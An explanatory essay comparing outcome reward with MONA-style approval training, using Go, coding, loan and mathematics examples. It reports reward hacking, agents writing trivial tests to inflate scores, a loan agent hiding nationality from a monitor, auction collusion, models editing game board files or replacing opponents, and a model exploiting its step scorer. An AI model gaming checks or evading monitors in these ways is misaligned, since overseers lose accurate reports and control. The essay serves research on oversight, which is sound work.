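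Byrnes agrees that programmers can usually fix such problems today. For example, one program in a boat-racing game learned to collect points by circling instead of finishing the race. Its programmers could see this, change the reward and retrain it. He expects this approach to work until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

The two DeepMind groups disagree less about current practice than their arguments suggest, since Farquhar and colleagues also preferred patching for 2025 systems.

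### When the rater can't see the whole board

Byrnes is also skeptical of training on approval. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), he examined a version he had learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. The AI thinks in isolation and then proposes a step. People score a small sample of these proposals without carrying them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to each one. Byrnes accepts that this would stop training from rewarding an AI for secretly gathering power, but he thinks a very advanced AI trained this way might be unable to do anything important.

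Move 37 is one of his reasons. An AI trained on approval won't take actions that are good for reasons people can't follow, and he thinks long, AI-assisted reviews would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. His other two reasons don't apply to Go.

First, a rater may lack the context to judge a proposal. An AI that has spent months designing an airplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but a rater who hasn't followed the design can't tell. Finding the question sensible isn't enough, because training favors whichever proposal scores highest. The rater has to be able to pick out the useful question from perhaps a million that look much like it.

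The second is that the AI may need to find something out. Suppose it proposes to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about one of the rules. The rater can't see whether the AI is really unsure, so the training rewards purchases that look as if they would settle somebody's doubts. A Go rater may misjudge the position but sees every stone, as both players do, so experiments with Go would probably underestimate the harm done by training on approval in a long project.

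One of MONA's developers has partly answered the point about context. The developer said that the rater of an agent that operates a computer would see everything the agent had done so far, and recommended also showing the rater the immediate result of each action. This should work for booking a restaurant, but for the airplane, reading the whole history might take nearly as long as designing the plane. The AI could explain its proposal, but Byrnes expects these explanations to gradually become manipulation wherever the rater can't check them.

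Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement and plan with a model of the world, and says his conclusions might not hold for language models. He also thought approval might have no downside with the AI systems of 2023, which were not very good at working things out for themselves.

### Is it the short-sightedness that helps?

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who argued against myopic training in 2020. His first objection was that it imposes a handicap, because a supervisor who rewards outcomes only has to recognize a good result, while one who gives approval has to predict every way an action might turn out to be useful. He thought training AlphaGo by judging its individual moves would have delayed it by years or decades. People can also judge a speech better once they have seen how the audience reacts.

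He also doubts that myopic training makes an agent safer. Let M(s, a) be the rater's approval of action a in situation s. Ngo shows that an ordinary reward with the same best policy always exists:

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, max M(s′, a′) is the highest approval available there, and γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 1. If the rater scores an action at 60 and would score the best next action at 55, the reward is 5. If the agent takes the best-rated action at every later step, the later scores cancel, and its total reward from now on is M(s, a). An agent that plans far ahead to maximize R therefore makes the same choices as a myopic agent that maximizes M. If getting high approval takes long-term planning, the agent will learn to plan even under myopic training.

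Ngo's mathematics is compatible with MONA's results. He changes the rewards when he changes the training method, while Farquhar and colleagues kept the rewards the same and only stopped training from passing them back to earlier actions. An agent trained with Ngo's formula would still be trained on a person's forecasts, with the same benefits and drawbacks. The formula does show that an agent can be trained on one step at a time and still plan many steps ahead, which Farquhar and colleagues accept.

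Ngo's third objection is that raters who predict well enough to train a competitive agent can also be manipulated. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a rater scores each paragraph by how well the finished book will sell, which requires imagining the rest of the book. If the agent plans to include propaganda and the rater predicts it accurately, the prediction might persuade the rater. A rater who predicts only vaguely is safer, but can't give credit for plans that depend on details, such as choosing the right bolts months before a rocket is finished.

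One of MONA's later developers replied that small errors in a reward can make disastrous behavior score highly, while small errors in approval rarely do. Nobody watching the boat would have approved of its circling. Ngo answered that a supervisor watching that closely could also notice and correct errors in an ordinary reward.

The developer was counting on a rater who, with the help of AI, stays more capable than the agent, but agreed that feedback from a weaker rater would probably have to focus on consequences. In Go, human raters are already weaker than the agent, since no professional is as strong as AlphaGo Zero. The argument for approval in other fields therefore depends partly on whether AI assistance can keep raters ahead of the agent, and unaided experts' reactions to AlphaGo don't test this.

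### Two tasks with a flawed score

Farquhar and colleagues' coding and loan experiments show how training on approval can help when the score is wrong. Both used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on tasks with only two steps.

In the coding task, the agent can write correct but very easy tests for its own program. For example, one problem asks whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, a program that always answers "True" passes every one. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, and it counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

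Suppose varied tests lead to a program that passes six out of ten, while easy tests lead to one that passes them all. Both sets of tests are correct. Ignoring some small penalties, the two steps earn 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with the varied tests and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 with the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total, so it rewards easy tests more, whereas MONA credits that step with 0.1 either way.

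In the loan task, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though a monitor penalized open mentions of it.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent learned to write | Correct but very easy | Correct and varied |
| Program's score on the agent's own tests | Higher | Lower |
| Program's score on separate, thorough tests | Lower | Higher |
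| Correct loan decisions | Nearly all | About 70 percent |
| Penalty for mentioning nationality, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Loan score after researchers switched the nationality | Fell sharply | Unchanged |

A developer who looked only at the training score and the monitor would have preferred ordinary reinforcement learning in both tasks. The coding agents trained with MONA also tried easy tests during training, but these tests earned no extra reward, so the agents did not learn to prefer them.

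Nothing in MONA's reward favored varied tests either. The model presumably wrote them because it had learned to before the experiment. A Go program that started from random play would have no such habits, and a rater indifferent between good and bad moves would teach it nothing. The researchers also had to tell the model it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved the problems too well to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

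A third experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some signaled a high spending limit by opening with a bid of 0.0001 and a low one by opening with 0.01. Their rewards jumped when they cooperated, but cooperation never lasted, and agents trained with either method ended up bidding up to their limits. The researchers blame the complicated training setup. Ordinary reinforcement learning evidently doesn't find every exploit that would increase reward.

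The researchers built the coding and loan tasks to contain an exploit, and neither task seems to contain a strange step that is the best one. So the tasks show the benefits of approval but hardly test the harm it could do by discouraging such a step.

### Changing the board instead of playing

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported that some language models tampered with the game when told to beat a strong chess engine. A human rater would easily reject this tampering without judging any chess moves.

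*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes similar behavior in tic-tac-toe. The models' opponent played perfectly, so an honest player could do no better than draw. Some models edited the file that stored the board so that they were one move from winning, or gave themselves an extra turn. Others tried to replace the opponent's program with a weaker one. When told not to lose, models often quit the game to avoid the risk, which breaks no rule but is probably not what the user wanted.

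These experiments don't show where the behavior comes from, but Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) provide better evidence on that in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. (Lindner also worked on MONA.) They built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended, and every model they tested did so at a noticeable rate in most of them. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially. Precautions taken when using the models lowered it but did not eliminate it. Training of this kind usually rewards correct answers, so the finding supports the worry about outcome reward, though it doesn't show that models trained on approval would have behaved better.

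A rater only has to know the rules to reject an edited board, but has to be right about the next hundred moves to reject a shoulder hit. People could therefore forbid cheating and judge everything else by its results. This would work very well in Go or chess, since a simple program can check whether a move is legal.

The same arrangement failed in the loan experiment because the agent got around the monitor. Forbidding cheating and rewarding results is safe only if the agent can't disguise the cheating. In the chess and tic-tac-toe tasks, developers could also keep the board file out of the model's reach, so nobody would need to detect tampering.

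### Answers that a computer can check

Mathematics is open-ended in ways that Go isn't, but a computer can check a finished proof written in a formal language. That makes mathematics a good subject for comparing the two kinds of reward.

Early results favored feedback on steps. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using school word problems. Both led to about the same number of correct answers, but feedback on steps led to sounder reasoning. A year later, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported better performance from feedback on steps. It also noted a safety benefit, because this feedback directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

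But those raters had an easier job than a MONA rater. Someone who marks a line of algebra mainly decides whether it is correct. A MONA rater using foresight must also decide whether the line will help solve the problem, because a correct line can be useless, just as a legal Go move can be bad.

Outcome reward also has a smaller theoretical disadvantage than people once assumed. If the training data cover the possible solutions well enough, the extra data needed to learn from final results rather than from individual steps is limited to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Such a factor doesn't grow exponentially, but it can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, it would be 10,000 for a solution of 100 steps.

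The case for training on outcomes became much stronger in 2025 with the release of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason largely from rewards for correct final answers. Its developers, whom Silver and Sutton quote, say they gave the model the right incentives and it developed advanced strategies without being taught them. They also tried using a learned model to score individual reasoning steps, but gave this up partly because the model being trained exploited the scorer's mistakes. That failure is evidence against automated raters, which any large training run on approval would need, but not against careful human raters.

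AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes formal proofs, is closer to AlphaGo. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis says a version of Google's Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. In 2026, AI systems solved long-open research problems, and computers checked some of the proofs.

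These results show that outcome reward can work outside board games. But they don't settle Silver and Sutton's dispute with MONA's developers, because a proof checker scores a proof almost as exactly as the rules of Go score a game. People still have to check whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. The proofs also don't show how much of the success came from outcome reward, since the strongest systems learned from huge amounts of human writing as well.

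Hassabis says that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that searches for better algorithms, had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. He describes the method as new but doesn't say that experts had seen and rejected it. A real counterpart to move 37 would be an approach that mathematicians called unpromising before it led to a proof.

### What other work lacks

Exact scoring is the most important feature of Go and chess that other tasks may lack. Its absence favors training on human approval when a capable agent can exploit the score and a person can see the problem in a single step, as with the boat. In other cases, an inexact score can still be better than approval. For example, the opinion of someone who eats a cake is an inexact score, but it is probably better than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

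Games are also quick to repeat. Detecting a five-percentage-point gain in the chance of winning takes about 400 games, which AlphaGo Zero played in roughly 21 seconds. At one trial a month, 400 trials would take 33 years. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue for judging the steps in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research because outcomes in these fields are unavailable. Ngo also accepts that training for plans lasting years or decades must rely partly on predictions.

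The difficulty of repeating such tasks is therefore a reason to train on approval, but it also makes approval less reliable. Go professionals developed their judgment over thousands of finished games, whereas nobody has seen the outcomes of thousands of energy policies. Experts misjudge moves even in Go, where they get such good feedback, so they could easily do worse in policy.

A lost game also does no harm. Where a failed experiment could injure people, it makes sense to ask for approval first, even if that means missing some good ideas. The protection comes from checking the step before the agent takes it. But in the scheme Byrnes describes, people review only a sample of the proposals and a program can carry out the rest automatically, so a dangerous step may go through unseen. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, though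 they don't know how small that would be for a strongly superhuman system. Refusing can also do harm, for example when a doctor rejects a strange treatment that would have worked.

Finally, everyone can see the whole board in Go and chess. When the agent knows much more about a project than the rater does, the rater's forecasts get worse while the result stays just as informative, which favors training on outcomes. In the airplane project, a rater would struggle to judge the question about the bolts, and the finished airplane, years later, would also provide very little evidence of whether asking it had helped.
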